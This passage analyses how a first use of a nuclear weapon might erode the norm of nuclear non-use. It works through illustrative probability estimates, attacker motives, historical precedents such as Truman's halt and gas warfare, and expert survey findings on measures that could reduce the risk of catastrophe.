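Tannenwald wrote in 2018 that one breach need not invalidate a norm, though repeated breaches erode it. She added that scholars disagree about how many it takes. Nuclear non-use may be more fragile than most norms if, as Schelling argued, much of its value lies in the unbroken record. Scouras regards the taboo as precious because he thinks small nuclear wars make larger ones more likely.

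Even if a first use changed nobody's behaviour, it would raise the estimated risk of another. With one use in 82 years, Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4% a year, double the present estimate. Expectations also affect behaviour. A government that holds back partly to preserve the precedent has less reason to do so once it is broken, and one that expects its enemy to use nuclear weapons may try to use them first.

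If a state used a nuclear weapon, the chance of further use would depend largely on what the attacker gained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the other eight nuclear-armed states has a 0.1% chance a year of using one, or about 0.8% together. The chance of 20 years without another use is then 85%. If the attacker won its war and faced only brief sanctions, and each of the eight became three times as likely to use a nuclear weapon, that chance would fall to 62%. If the attacker ended up defeated and isolated, and each became half as likely, it would rise to 92%.

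The attacker's motive would matter too. Bunn lists six reasons why a leader might strike first, including to pre-empt an expected attack, to save the state, and to coerce an opponent. A launch after a false alarm would frighten everybody but would not teach governments that they can gain from using nuclear weapons. A single low-yield strike that forced a neighbour to surrender would be the worst precedent, especially if it killed few people, because it would give others an example to copy. The median respondent to Williams and colleagues' survey thought an accidental explosion would leave the risk of nuclear catastrophe unchanged.

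There are precedents for restoring non-use after a weapon has been used. The present nuclear record began when Truman ordered a stop after two bombings in three days, but no other country had a bomb, so none could retaliate or use one itself. Gas is a less encouraging precedent. Armies used it on a huge scale in the First World War, and the ban that followed mainly protected countries that could retaliate in kind. If the nuclear norm recovered in the same way, it might restrain the nuclear powers from attacking each other while leaving other countries more exposed than they are now.

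Events in the first hours might determine which of these outcomes followed, since the victim, its allies and the attacker would all be guessing what came next. The specialists whom Williams and colleagues surveyed thought that a communications network linking the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states, built to survive physical damage and cyberattacks, would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. They gave it only a 15% chance of being built. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which summarises the same research, respondents thought a no-first-use policy mattered less.
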